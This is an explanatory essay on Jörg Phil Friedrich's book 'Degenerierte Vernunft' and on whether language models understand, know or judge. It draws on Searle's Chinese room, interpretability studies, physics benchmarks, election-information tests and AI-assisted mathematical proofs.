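# Jörg Phil Friedrich's essays and commentary on ChatGPT and language models

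## Friedrich, his book and his shorter pieces on chatbots

Jörg Phil Friedrich is a philosopher and IT entrepreneur in Münster who writes for German newspapers and magazines. His earlier books were about God and about optimism. In 2023 the Munich publisher Claudius published his *Degenerierte Vernunft* ("Degenerate Reason"), a 125-page essay on artificial intelligence and the nature of thinking. In it he argues that chatbots such as ChatGPT produce text without understanding it, and that their success should make people rethink what human intelligence is. He is not the historian Jörg Friedrich, who wrote *Der Brand*, about the Allied bombing of German cities.

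OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the book is among the early German responses. The following April, Albrecht (2023) wrote a background paper on such systems for the German parliament, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*. Later that year, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig opened an issue of APuZ (2023), the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, by asking whether AI will replace us, which she says is one of the questions experts hear most often. Friedrich instead asks which human abilities people had wrongly taken for the essential ones.

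### What a language model does

Friedrich's argument depends on how these programs work. Zweig recalls in APuZ that researchers in the early 1980s tried to make computers intelligent by explaining the world to them. The results were large rule systems, including translation programs with 50,000 rules and enormous vocabulary lists.

A language model learns from a huge collection of text instead of following a rulebook of that kind. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the real next token is known. If the network gave that token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and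 about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

A trained language model generates text one token at a time. Given "The capital of France is", it puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token, appends it and feeds the longer text back into the model until it picks a token that marks the end. The model's information about France is spread across its parameters, not looked up in a list of capitals, and the procedure is the same whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

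A model that has had only this training continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a usable chatbot by training it further on sample dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. When Friedrich wrote his book, training consisted mostly of these stages. Since then, developers have added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and current models often write out long intermediate working before they answer. The description of a chatbot as an imitator of human text fits the early stages of training better than this later one.

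### The shorter pieces

A search for Friedrich's full name at *Die Welt*, *der Freitag* and Deutschlandfunk Kultur found no essays, columns or broadcasts by him on AI from 2023 to 2026. The search did not cover the online magazine *Telepolis* or the broadcaster SWR, which may have published such pieces. Without a series of dated pieces to compare with the book, it is not yet clear whether he has changed his mind since.

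Friedrich's earlier work on digital technology helps with understanding the book, though. The philosophy repository PhilArchive lists two such texts with abstracts on its catalogue page *Results for 'T. Friedrich'*. In a contribution to the 2013 Kirchentag, the German Protestant church congress, Friedrich starts from the fishermen among Jesus's disciples, busy with their nets, and asks in the title whether people are networked or entangled. A 2018 article on the origins of the digital world is more relevant. Friedrich writes there that digital communication mostly lets people swap the roles of sender and recipient or hold both at once. He attributes its spread mainly to a longer history of translating analogue material and sees digital technology as just the fitting medium.

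Friedrich (2022), in *Viel Neuland für Jürgen Habermas*, makes the same kind of argument against a far more famous philosopher. Habermas argued that the internet and social media were transforming the political public sphere, with grave consequences for democracy. Friedrich, reviewing the book in *der Freitag*, sees much less change. He says that people in online filter bubbles talk much as they did in the works canteen or at the pub table, and that publishers' web portals continue their printed newspapers. Most of the information people share on social media comes from those same newsrooms, he says, and sharing a link is like telling another reader about an article, as people always did. He thinks Habermas's picture of the online world is ten or even twenty years out of date.

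Like the book, the 2018 article and the review look for something older that explains a new technology, though neither is about chatbots. In the review, Friedrich criticizes Habermas for telling the history of the public sphere as a story of decline. This criticism is odd given that Friedrich's own book, published a year later, has "degenerate" in its title.

### The book and its title

In *Jörg Phil Friedrich*, a review for the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft*, Riethmüller (2024) found Friedrich's book easy to read, with no prior knowledge needed. He also credited Friedrich with asking the real questions at a time when most talk about generative AI was speculation.

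Friedrich says the essay begins with the words "artificial" and "natural". This is a sensible starting point because "artificial" is ambiguous. Artificial light is real light, but an artificial flower is not a real flower. It matters a good deal which of the two artificial intelligence resembles.

Friedrich next distinguishes "intelligence" from "reason", which he observes are treated as more or less the same thing in the public debate. He proposes that intelligence is "the practice of understanding", and it evidently goes beyond reason. Riethmüller asks how and by what means it does so, and evidently did not find the answer in the book.

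If intelligence is the practice of understanding, a program that understands nothing has no intelligence, however good its answers are, and no test of its abilities could change that. The argument then depends on showing that the program understands nothing. The word "practice" might also be a problem for Friedrich. A practice is something one takes part in, and people usually judge whether someone has mastered one by watching what they do, which is the kind of evidence on which chatbots do best.

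Friedrich spends about a chapter explaining how AI works, then turns to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a questioner, communicating only in writing, can tell a machine from a human. He then separates weak AI, which performs tasks without having a mind, from strong AI, which would really think and which long dominated the popular imagination. By this distinction, ChatGPT and similar systems are weak AI. Siding with the American philosopher John Searle, he concludes that the way these systems work has nothing to do with human intelligence, and he compares them to a trained circus animal. Towards the end he invokes the "wild beauty of natural reason", and he closes by considering the prospects for strong AI.

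To degenerate is to fall away from one's own kind, so the "degenerate reason" of the title should still be related to reason. Yet Friedrich also holds that we can learn nothing about what makes up human reason from how AI systems function. It is unclear how AI can be a decayed form of reason if it has nothing to do with reason.

The two claims fit together if reason decayed in people before the machines existed, as Riethmüller's summary suggests. He reports that for Friedrich the degenerate reason of AI follows logically from a one-sided rationality, carried away by technical novelty and reduced to scientism, roughly the belief that only the methods of natural science yield knowledge. On this reading, modern societies first narrowed their idea of reason to what science and engineering could use, then built machines that meet this narrower standard.

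This is coherent as cultural criticism but weaker as an explanation of chatbots. The translation programs of the 1980s, with their explicit rules, look much more like products of a narrow technical rationality than language models do, since language models are trained on novels, sermons, gossip and bad poetry as well as textbooks. Cheap computing power, better training methods and the mass of text on the web explain their arrival quite well, without any account of what happened to reason. Friedrich would probably reply that these conditions made the machines possible, but that he is asking why people were so ready to see reason in them. That is a fair question, but answering it would explain how people responded to chatbots, not the chatbots themselves.

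### Machine-made art and what makes people human

Friedrich makes his most provocative claim on pages 8 and 9. He defends human thinking without appealing to creativity, which machines supposedly lack. He suggests that humanity may have misunderstood its own nature by treating certain products as the highest human achievements. People came to pursue procedures and goals for their own sake because they considered them especially creative or masterly. Now that a machine can produce something comparable, he thinks people can recognise that what had looked so special was a plaything, a distraction that hid what really makes them human.

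The reasoning seems to be that a machine that understands nothing can produce works comparable to ours, so producing such works does not take understanding. On this reasoning, understanding is what matters about human beings, so their works were never what mattered about them.

Riethmüller calls this a strong thesis on which opinions may certainly differ. He doesn't argue the point further, but he contrasts it with Schiller's letters on aesthetic education, which hold that human beings are fully human only when they play. Friedrich says art turned out to be *Spielerei*, which means something like fiddling about and comes from the same root as Schiller's word for play. Intentionally or not, he dismisses art with a word closely related to the one Schiller used as praise.

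A harder difficulty comes from Friedrich's own case against chatbots, which requires that identical results can come from quite different activities. A circus animal can give the right answer without knowing what it is doing, and nobody concludes from this that arithmetic was always a trick. By the same reasoning, a machine's sonnet should not show that writing sonnets was a distraction. The person who wrote one may have been trying to understand a death or a love affair, which would be a practice of understanding in Friedrich's sense. Human art would lose its standing only if the product alone counted, and then the chatbot's good answers should count in its favour.

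A weaker version of the thesis is still defensible. Friedrich could say that people had come to value the finished work and the display of mastery more than what the maker was doing, and that easily produced machine imitations show this was a mistake. His phrase about procedures and goals taking on a life of their own fits this reading, and the "may" in his first sentence suggests some caution. But his talk of a plaything and a distraction makes a much stronger claim.

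Riethmüller describes the book's aim as correcting a mistaken view of human reason, with the latest AI giving people an occasion to reconsider what human intelligence consists in. So in Friedrich's view, we can learn a great deal about ourselves from being impressed by what the machines produce, even though their inner workings teach us nothing about reason.

### What the reviewer missed

Riethmüller sees the frame of reference as the weakness. He objects that Friedrich defines reason without drawing on Descartes, Kant or the poststructuralists' many critiques of the concept. Friedrich's standard is always what "we" mean when we speak of intelligence or of something artificial, which is ordinary usage as he hears it. Starting from everyday words is a respectable method in philosophy, and an essay for the general public can do without a survey of Kant. But usage is changing. Many people now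 readily say that a chatbot "understood" their question, and anyone who appeals to what we say has to explain why such usage doesn't count. Friedrich himself had advised readers of Habermas to keep a critical distance from premises presented as beyond doubt, especially when they sound plausible.

The review's complaint about forerunners is more specific. It names two people who argued before Friedrich that modernity suffers from an overgrown technical rationality, and whom he does not mention. Ludwig Klages, whom Riethmüller counts among the problematic predecessors, described the intellect as the enemy of the soul in a vast work published from 1929 onward. He was also an antisemite. Herbert Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that technological rationality had become a form of domination, and drew left-wing political conclusions from it.

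Klages and Marcuse start from a similar complaint but reach very different conclusions, so a reader will want to know where Friedrich departs from each. The "wild beauty" of natural reason sounds like Klages, though Friedrich puts reason on the side of life and Klages considered it life's enemy. If critics could reach this diagnosis decades before anyone built a chatbot, then chatbots at most illustrate it, and Friedrich needs some other reason for thinking it true.

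Riethmüller also finds that Friedrich's book leaves out the entire current philosophical debate about AI, most of which is American. This omission is conspicuous in a book that sides with Searle, because the journal that published his argument in 1980 printed more than two dozen replies in the same issue.

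## The argument that chatbots write without understanding

The core of Friedrich's case against chatbots is a passage on pages 71 and 72 of *Degenerierte Vernunft*, which Riethmüller quotes at length. Broken into steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems come about differently from human thought and run on different principles.
2. Their workings therefore have nothing to do with human intelligence and tell us nothing about what makes up human reason.
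3. Like a trained circus animal, an AI system does not know what it is doing or what its answers mean to us.
4. Text has a meaning of its own only if its producer knows what it means.
5. So a chatbot's text, however fluent, has no meaning of its own.

Friedrich doesn't state the fourth step in the quoted passage, but he needs something like it to conclude from the machine's ignorance that its text is meaningless. Riethmüller, otherwise a fairly critical reader, thinks Friedrich convincingly shows that the chatter of ChatGPT and similar programs is communication without meaning.

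Friedrich moves too quickly from "different principles" to "nothing to do with". A pendulum clock and a quartz watch work on different principles, yet both keep time. Someone who had only seen pendulum clocks could even learn from the watch that a clock needs a steady oscillation but not a swinging weight. Friedrich may well be right that language models come about in an alien way, since no child learns to speak by reading trillions of words, but that alone doesn't show that the models understand nothing. His argument therefore depends on the claim that the system doesn't know what it is doing, and for this he relies on Searle.

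### The Chinese room

In Searle's thought experiment, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He uses an English rulebook to look up which characters to write in response, recognising them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and he passes back the answers. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

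Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the man's position. A program handles symbols by their form, which philosophers call syntax, while a mind has thoughts that are about something, which they call semantics. The man can follow every rule for handling the symbols without knowing what they mean, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He was thinking of programs with handwritten rules, but the argument doesn't depend on this. The rulebook could instead contain a language model's parameters, with instructions for multiplying and adding them.

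The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a person understands English though no single neuron does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply argue that one head could then hold two systems, an English speaker who doesn't understand the conversation and a Chinese speaker who does. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in the second speaker is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

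He has a point, but his own answer relies on a scenario that is hard to imagine. A model with 100 billion parameters needs very roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At one multiplication per second, without sleep, the man would take about 3,000 years to produce a single token. It is hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't be going on in such a person, yet the thought experiment is persuasive mostly because we are confident that nothing would be. Searle shows that the man needn't understand, but neither his argument nor the systems reply settles whether anything else does.

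Friedrich also goes further than Searle. Searle accepted "weak AI", by which he meant the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but he denied that a program explains how people understand questions just by answering them. Friedrich claims that we can learn nothing about human reason from how AI works, which would rule out much of weak AI.

The philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter came to a similar conclusion about ChatGPT in a guest article for *Die Welt*, headlined with the claim that AI can write like Shakespeare but only copies. According to a summary by bidt, a Bavarian research institute on whose board Nida-Rümelin sat, they argue that chatbots mostly get the syntax right but have no semantics. They also call chatbots "large, highly effective plagiarism machines" that pick up phrases from certain contexts and reproduce them.

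The claim that a machine lacks semantics is separate from the claim that it copies. The man in the Chinese room isn't plagiarising anyone, since he may produce answers that nobody has written before. Copying is also much easier to test for. Nida-Rümelin and Winter have a more practical purpose than Friedrich. They worry that a chatbot gives one answer without alternatives, passes on biases in its data and has no moral compass, and they want people to check what it tells them.

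### The trained animal

Friedrich's circus animal seems to answer a question that we normally think only a rational being could answer. A real animal once seemed to do the same, though it was not an ordinary circus act.

Around 1900 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Clever Hans could apparently add, spell, tell the time and solve small puzzles. When von Osten asked which number leaves three after nine is taken away, Hans tapped twelve times. The Prussian ministry of culture appointed a commission, which included a circus director, and it found no trickery. The commission thought von Osten's methods looked more like primary school teaching than animal training.

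The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans seldom answered correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood far away. As the taps approached the right number, questioners slightly changed their posture, breathing and expression without realizing it. Hans, who was good at reading people, stopped when he noticed these changes, so the questioner was doing the arithmetic for him.

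A comparable test for a language model would use questions whose answers the model can't get from the questioner or a published source. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, with numerical answers that are hard to guess. An expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using an agent program that let it search the web and run calculations, solved 49 of them without hints.

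The score looked lower at first because the graders had marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions and that Astra's answers were right. This is close to the reverse of what happened with Hans, since a horse that follows the questioner's cues will stop at the questioner's number even when that number is wrong.

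The test has limitations. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once under each condition. They also can't rule out that answers leaked into a model's training data, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. But leakage is a poor explanation for the cases where the specialist was wrong, because a leaked solution would have contained the same error.

Astra clearly relies heavily on memory. Without web access it still solved 46 problems, many of which need detailed formulas from the literature, so it must have absorbed much of that literature in training. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. Still, the label "plagiarism machine" doesn't fit. One problem asks for a calculation about black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper covers the five-dimensional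 case. Two weaker agents copied the paper's formulas unchanged and got the answer wrong, as Nida-Rümelin and Winter would lead one to expect. Astra got it right, which required adapting the equations.

This refutes part of Friedrich's comparison. The animal only seems to answer the question, because it is responding to something else, such as a raised eyebrow, whereas Astra's results depended on the physics in the problem. But Friedrich also says that the animal doesn't know what it is doing or what this means for us. A high score doesn't show otherwise, since a pocket calculator multiplies better than any physicist and nobody thinks it knows what a number is.

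The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. It would converse perfectly by looking up its replies. Nobody could build one because there are far too many possible conversations, so a program that solves new problems must use a more compact method. Success on unpublished problems is good evidence that a program uses a general procedure, though whether that procedure amounts to understanding is a separate question.

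It is also hard to judge the quality of an argument from its final number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, marked answers to physics problems part by part. They included 43 problems that change the theoretical conditions and require the model to work out what follows. Without access to outside sources, the five models tested completely solved between 19% and 74% of these. Tools helped four of the models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. This gives Friedrich some support, if understanding a theory includes seeing what would change if its assumptions did. But the wide spread between models suggests that the weakness isn't a fixed feature of the technology. Low marks in physics also need careful interpretation. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade such tests and concluded that some evaluations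 were broken and that models had nearly reached the maximum score on the leading ones.

### Looking inside a model

If behaviour can't settle the matter, it makes sense to look at the procedure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the similar reason that one can learn only so much by talking to a model, just as people can't report all the details of how their own brains work.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million "features". Many features activate for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers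 traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised a similar sentence. The diagram suggested that it also took an intermediate step, in which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features without changing the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

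They also had the model write rhyming couplets. Features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were often active before the second line began, and they affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it got to the end of the line, since it produces one token at a time. When they inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the new line ended on that word 70% of the time. This is planning in at least a modest sense, though they found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

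A third experiment bears more directly on the Chinese room. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the model used much of the same machinery for all three. They then took features for "synonym" from an English prompt and substituted them for the "opposite" features. The model produced a suitable synonym in each language, although the researchers had to boost the inserted features to about six times their normal strength. So the model has something that stands for smallness whatever the language, rather than separate rulebooks of French and Chinese characters.

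The addition results fit Friedrich's argument better. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another, then combined the two. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, so it did not know how it had done the sum. People often can't explain how they do things either. Most native German speakers would struggle to state the word-order rules they follow.

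This evidence has large limitations. Lindsey and colleagues, who worked for the company that sells the model, got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Their substitute network copies the model imperfectly and doesn't explain its attention mechanism, which moves information between words. They offer the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a survey of how the model usually works.

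Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that how AI works has nothing to do with human thinking. A person would also go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while the addition method is partly familiar and partly strange. But the results don't refute Searle, who could say that people attached the label "Texas" to a pattern of numbers, and that the model only ever handled the numbers.

How good this answer is depends on what gives a word its meaning. Some philosophers hold that it is largely the word's role in reasoning. On that view, the Texas features already have a little semantics, since the right conclusions follow when they change. Donald Davidson argued that more is necessary. He thought that a speaker can mean something by its words only if it acts in the world, and that others can tell what it means only if they share that world with it. The chatbot of early 2023 only exchanged text,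 so it fell well short of this. An agent that runs a calculation, reads the result and changes course comes somewhat closer, although its world still consists mostly of files. Davidson's view would give Friedrich a much better reason for his conclusion than the example of the circus animal does, but he would also have to reconsider that conclusion as the machines change.

### What "we" mean by understanding

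Davidson is the kind of philosopher Riethmüller finds missing from the book. The best defence of Friedrich's reliance on everyday usage comes from J. L. Austin, who said that ordinary language is the first word on a question, though not the last. Everyday terms preserve distinctions that generations of speakers have found useful. A philosopher who defines "understanding" from scratch can easily end up with a clear answer to a different question from the one people are asking.

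This defence can also account for people who casually say that a chatbot understood them. People have long said that an automatic door "knows" when someone is coming, but they take it back when asked whether they mean it. Friedrich could say that usage counts only if speakers stand by it when questioned.

But ordinary usage doesn't support Friedrich's conclusion. To find out whether a pupil has really understood something, a teacher asks the pupil to explain it in other words or apply it to a new case. She would be impressed by a pupil who found a mistake in the answer key. These are our everyday tests for understanding, and the best models now pass many of them. Friedrich can insist that passing isn't enough, and Searle gives him a reason to. If he does, he is correcting ordinary usage with a theory and needs to say what the theory is.

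Friedrich could have drawn on several criteria for understanding from the philosophical tradition, though some would not have supported his argument. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, and a chatbot does rather well by that test. Kant's criterion would have suited Friedrich better, because it ties understanding to a self-aware subject who can recognise thoughts as its own, and neither a physics score nor a diagram of features shows that there is such a subject.

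In *Maschinendämmerung*, Hayner (2025) instead draws on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's critique of reason reduced to a mere instrument. He writes that language models seem to fulfil their diagnosis almost uncannily, because the computer now openly eliminates the bodily side of thinking. This is close to what Friedrich means by degenerate reason, and Hayner at least identifies something the machine lacks. He also stresses that AI rests only on existing data, but this point is weaker now that models work out results that weren't in the data. The argument about the missing body is more promising. It is easy to see why a body might matter for understanding "hunger" or "cold", but Friedrich would have to explain why it should matter for understanding a proof about prime numbers.

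## Whether chatbot output can count as knowledge or judgment

According to Riethmüller, Friedrich denies in his book that chatbots understand what they write. The step from there to a warning against taking their output for knowledge or judgment is a reconstruction based on that report. Roughly, the argument would be that knowing or judging something requires understanding what one is saying, and chatbots lack this understanding, so they neither know nor judge, whatever they write.

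If the premises are right, so is the conclusion, but it is about the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot when voter registration closes wants to know whether the answer is true and whether she has good reason to believe it. If she relies on it and loses her vote, she will also want to know who is responsible. Whether the machine understands matters much more to some of these questions than to others.

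### True and false answers

"Registration closes on Monday" is true if registration closes on Monday, whoever or whatever says it. A chatbot's words can be true or false because they derive from texts by people who used those words to talk about things, and its readers use them the same way. They differ in this from the trail of Hilary Putnam's imagined ant, which happens to look like Winston Churchill but, Putnam argued, isn't a drawing of him. Friedrich's argument might seem to imply that chatbot output is neither true nor false, as marks without meaning are. But if he held that the output meant nothing at all, he couldn't say that chatbots get things wrong.

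Chatbots do get things wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven AI products common voter questions. The products included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two of Google's search features. By late October, the study had covered 151,872 answers about 63 contested races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

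McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that 13.9% of October's chatbot answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of the answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives an example from Michigan's 4th congressional district, where Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

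Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings.

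A lack of understanding doesn't explain these numbers very well. On Friedrich's view, all seven products lack it equally, yet Claude's error rate was about three times ChatGPT's. Registration deadlines are also arbitrary, so everyone has to look them up, and an old leaflet will mislead a professor of constitutional law as easily as it misleads a chatbot. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that 6% of answers to general questions in English were outdated and another 6% inaccurate. ISD picked states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were under dispute, so its questions were probably harder than average.

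Gardner's finding of significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions fits Friedrich's view better. A clerk who knows the deadline would give the same date in both languages. The chatbots may have found different web pages, but in that case they passed on what they found without noticing that it conflicted with the answer they would have given in the other language.

### Reasons to believe an answer

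Most of the October answers on voting logistics were neither wrong nor outdated, but a voter couldn't tell from the wording whether the answer she got was one of them. If she believed a correct answer only because it sounded confident, she was right partly by luck, and philosophers since Plato have hesitated to call that knowledge.

Reinhardt (2024) makes a related point in an article for the Catholic Academy in Bavaria. We learn almost everything we know from what other people told us or left in writing. Reinhardt argues that ChatGPT's texts rest on neither factual knowledge nor expertise. Friedrich needs this premise for his argument. If a listener learns something only when the speaker knows it, and the chatbot knows nothing, then nobody learns anything from a chatbot.

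The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a well-known counterexample to that view of testimony. A teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds nevertheless teaches it accurately, because that is her job. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved, although the teacher doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Friedrich could object that the teacher, unlike a chatbot, at least understands the lesson. But we learn the temperature from a thermometer, which understands nothing, because we have reason to think it is reliable. Readers of a chatbot's output need a comparable reason to trust it.

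Mathematics can supply an unusually good one. Consider a polynomial p in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Its degree is d, so no term multiplies more than d variables together. A variable's influence is how much p changes on average when that variable flips. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if p varies appreciably from input to input, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d. This bound doesn't depend on n, so if d is small, at least one variable must matter noticeably even when there are a trillion of them.

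They cared about this because of quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can look up an influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. The polynomial's value then gives the likely answer, and for most inputs this takes at most a fixed power of T lookups. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers have no exponential advantage in the number of reads.

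PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the conjecture had been proved. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model. The proof shows that some variable has influence of at least about 1/d⁶. In his blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believes it because Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified it and human experts have gone through it.

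Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It doesn't understand what a quantum computer is, and it is about as close to Searle's man with the rulebook as any real program. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they had in mind, which takes understanding. But the certificate would be just as good if the model that found the proof understood nothing. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be fallacious, so understanding the subject was not enough to get it right.

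Understanding still mattered after the proof was found. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise the argument into four main steps, relate each to existing mathematics, and deliberately accept weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. They also used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof, so the work was not simply divided between machines that found it and humans who understood it.

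A month earlier, Aaronson (2026) described a less comfortable case in *Shtetl-Optimized*. OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. That proof also has a Lean certificate, but at the time almost no human had understood any of the results. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

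Here mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing a theorem but very little idea why it was true. If intelligence is the practice of understanding, as Friedrich proposes, the readers were plainly still missing something. Friedrich's warning is better when it concerns what readers lack rather than what the machine lacks, but even then it is limited, because the same models can help readers catch up. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra for two key properties of one component of the proof, and it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper.

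### Forecasts and verdicts

Judgments about what will probably happen can be scored, although no certificate exists for them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots on questions about future events. Each side gives probabilities, and the score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A 20-point lead typically means that one side gave the actual outcome a probability about a fifth higher than the other side did.

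In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 over the summer, a statistical tie. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

Such a tie doesn't prove that the sides are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Only a selected group of bots tied with the professionals. Still, nobody can copy the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, although a bot can borrow from published odds and expert commentary, as human forecasters do.

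Whether chatbot output counts as judgment depends on what the word means. Kant described judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He pointed out that no further rule can teach this ability, since applying that rule would also require judgment. People get better at it through examples and practice. Language models fit this description surprisingly well, at least from the outside, since they learn from examples rather than explicit rules.

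The German word for judgment, *Urteil*, also means a court's verdict, which is more than an accurate estimate. A bot that predicted every sentence a court handed down would still not have sentenced anyone, because a judge has the authority to settle the matter, must give reasons, and is responsible for the result.

The machine's understanding matters most for the question of responsibility. We don't blame those who couldn't grasp what they were doing, so if Friedrich is right that chatbots can't, they can't be held responsible for anything. Responsibility then stays with the people who build them, sell them or rely on them. Even if he is wrong, it wouldn't automatically move to the machine. A senior civil servant often understands a file far better than the minister, but the minister still answers to parliament for the decision.

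In a test by NPR, four of five chatbots, when pushed, produced lists of candidates to vote for. A list might suit a voter's views very well, but she is still responsible for her vote.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, based his 1976 critique of AI on a similar thought. In the book, published in German as *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Vernunft* ("The Power of Computers and the Powerlessness of Reason"), he argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them. This argument has the advantage that better forecasts don't weaken it.

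### Moral advice

The Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel would leave more to AI. In *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“*, a newspaper report on a debate at the philosophy festival phil.Cologne in June 2026, Bos describes him as wanting to leave moral questions to AI. Frank's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel* presents a milder position, that AI can improve our moral judgment but should have limits.

Gabriel and Friedrich may agree about how machines work. In his 2018 book *Der Sinn des Denkens*, Gabriel denied that computers think. If he still holds this view, the two disagree about what follows from it, and on the milder position Gabriel seems to be right. For example, a chatbot might point out that someone excuses a lie in a friend that she condemned in a colleague. She can judge for herself whether the comparison is fair, so it hardly matters whether the chatbot understood it.

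If she instead leaves the question to the machine, she needs a reason to trust its answer. Metaculus can score a forecast once the event has happened, but there will never be a published answer against which to check whether she should have moved her father into a nursing home. Gabriel is a moral realist, meaning he thinks moral facts exist independently of what people believe. But even if there is a right answer, that doesn't help anyone find out how often a chatbot gives it.

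Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that we should want to understand why an act is wrong as well as believe correctly that it is, and that taking someone's word for it doesn't give us that understanding. Her argument applies to human advisers as well as chatbots. Friedrich could adopt it without proving anything about machines, since a person who defers on moral questions gives up some of her own practice in understanding them.

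### Sorting people

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff is at least as critical of AI as Friedrich, but for different reasons. In *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, an account of his appearance on a Swiss television programme, Mühlhoff (2026) says the real dangers are the growing entanglement of technology companies with the state and fascist tendencies around influential people in AI. He also calls AI a *Menschensortiertechnologie*, a technology for sorting people.

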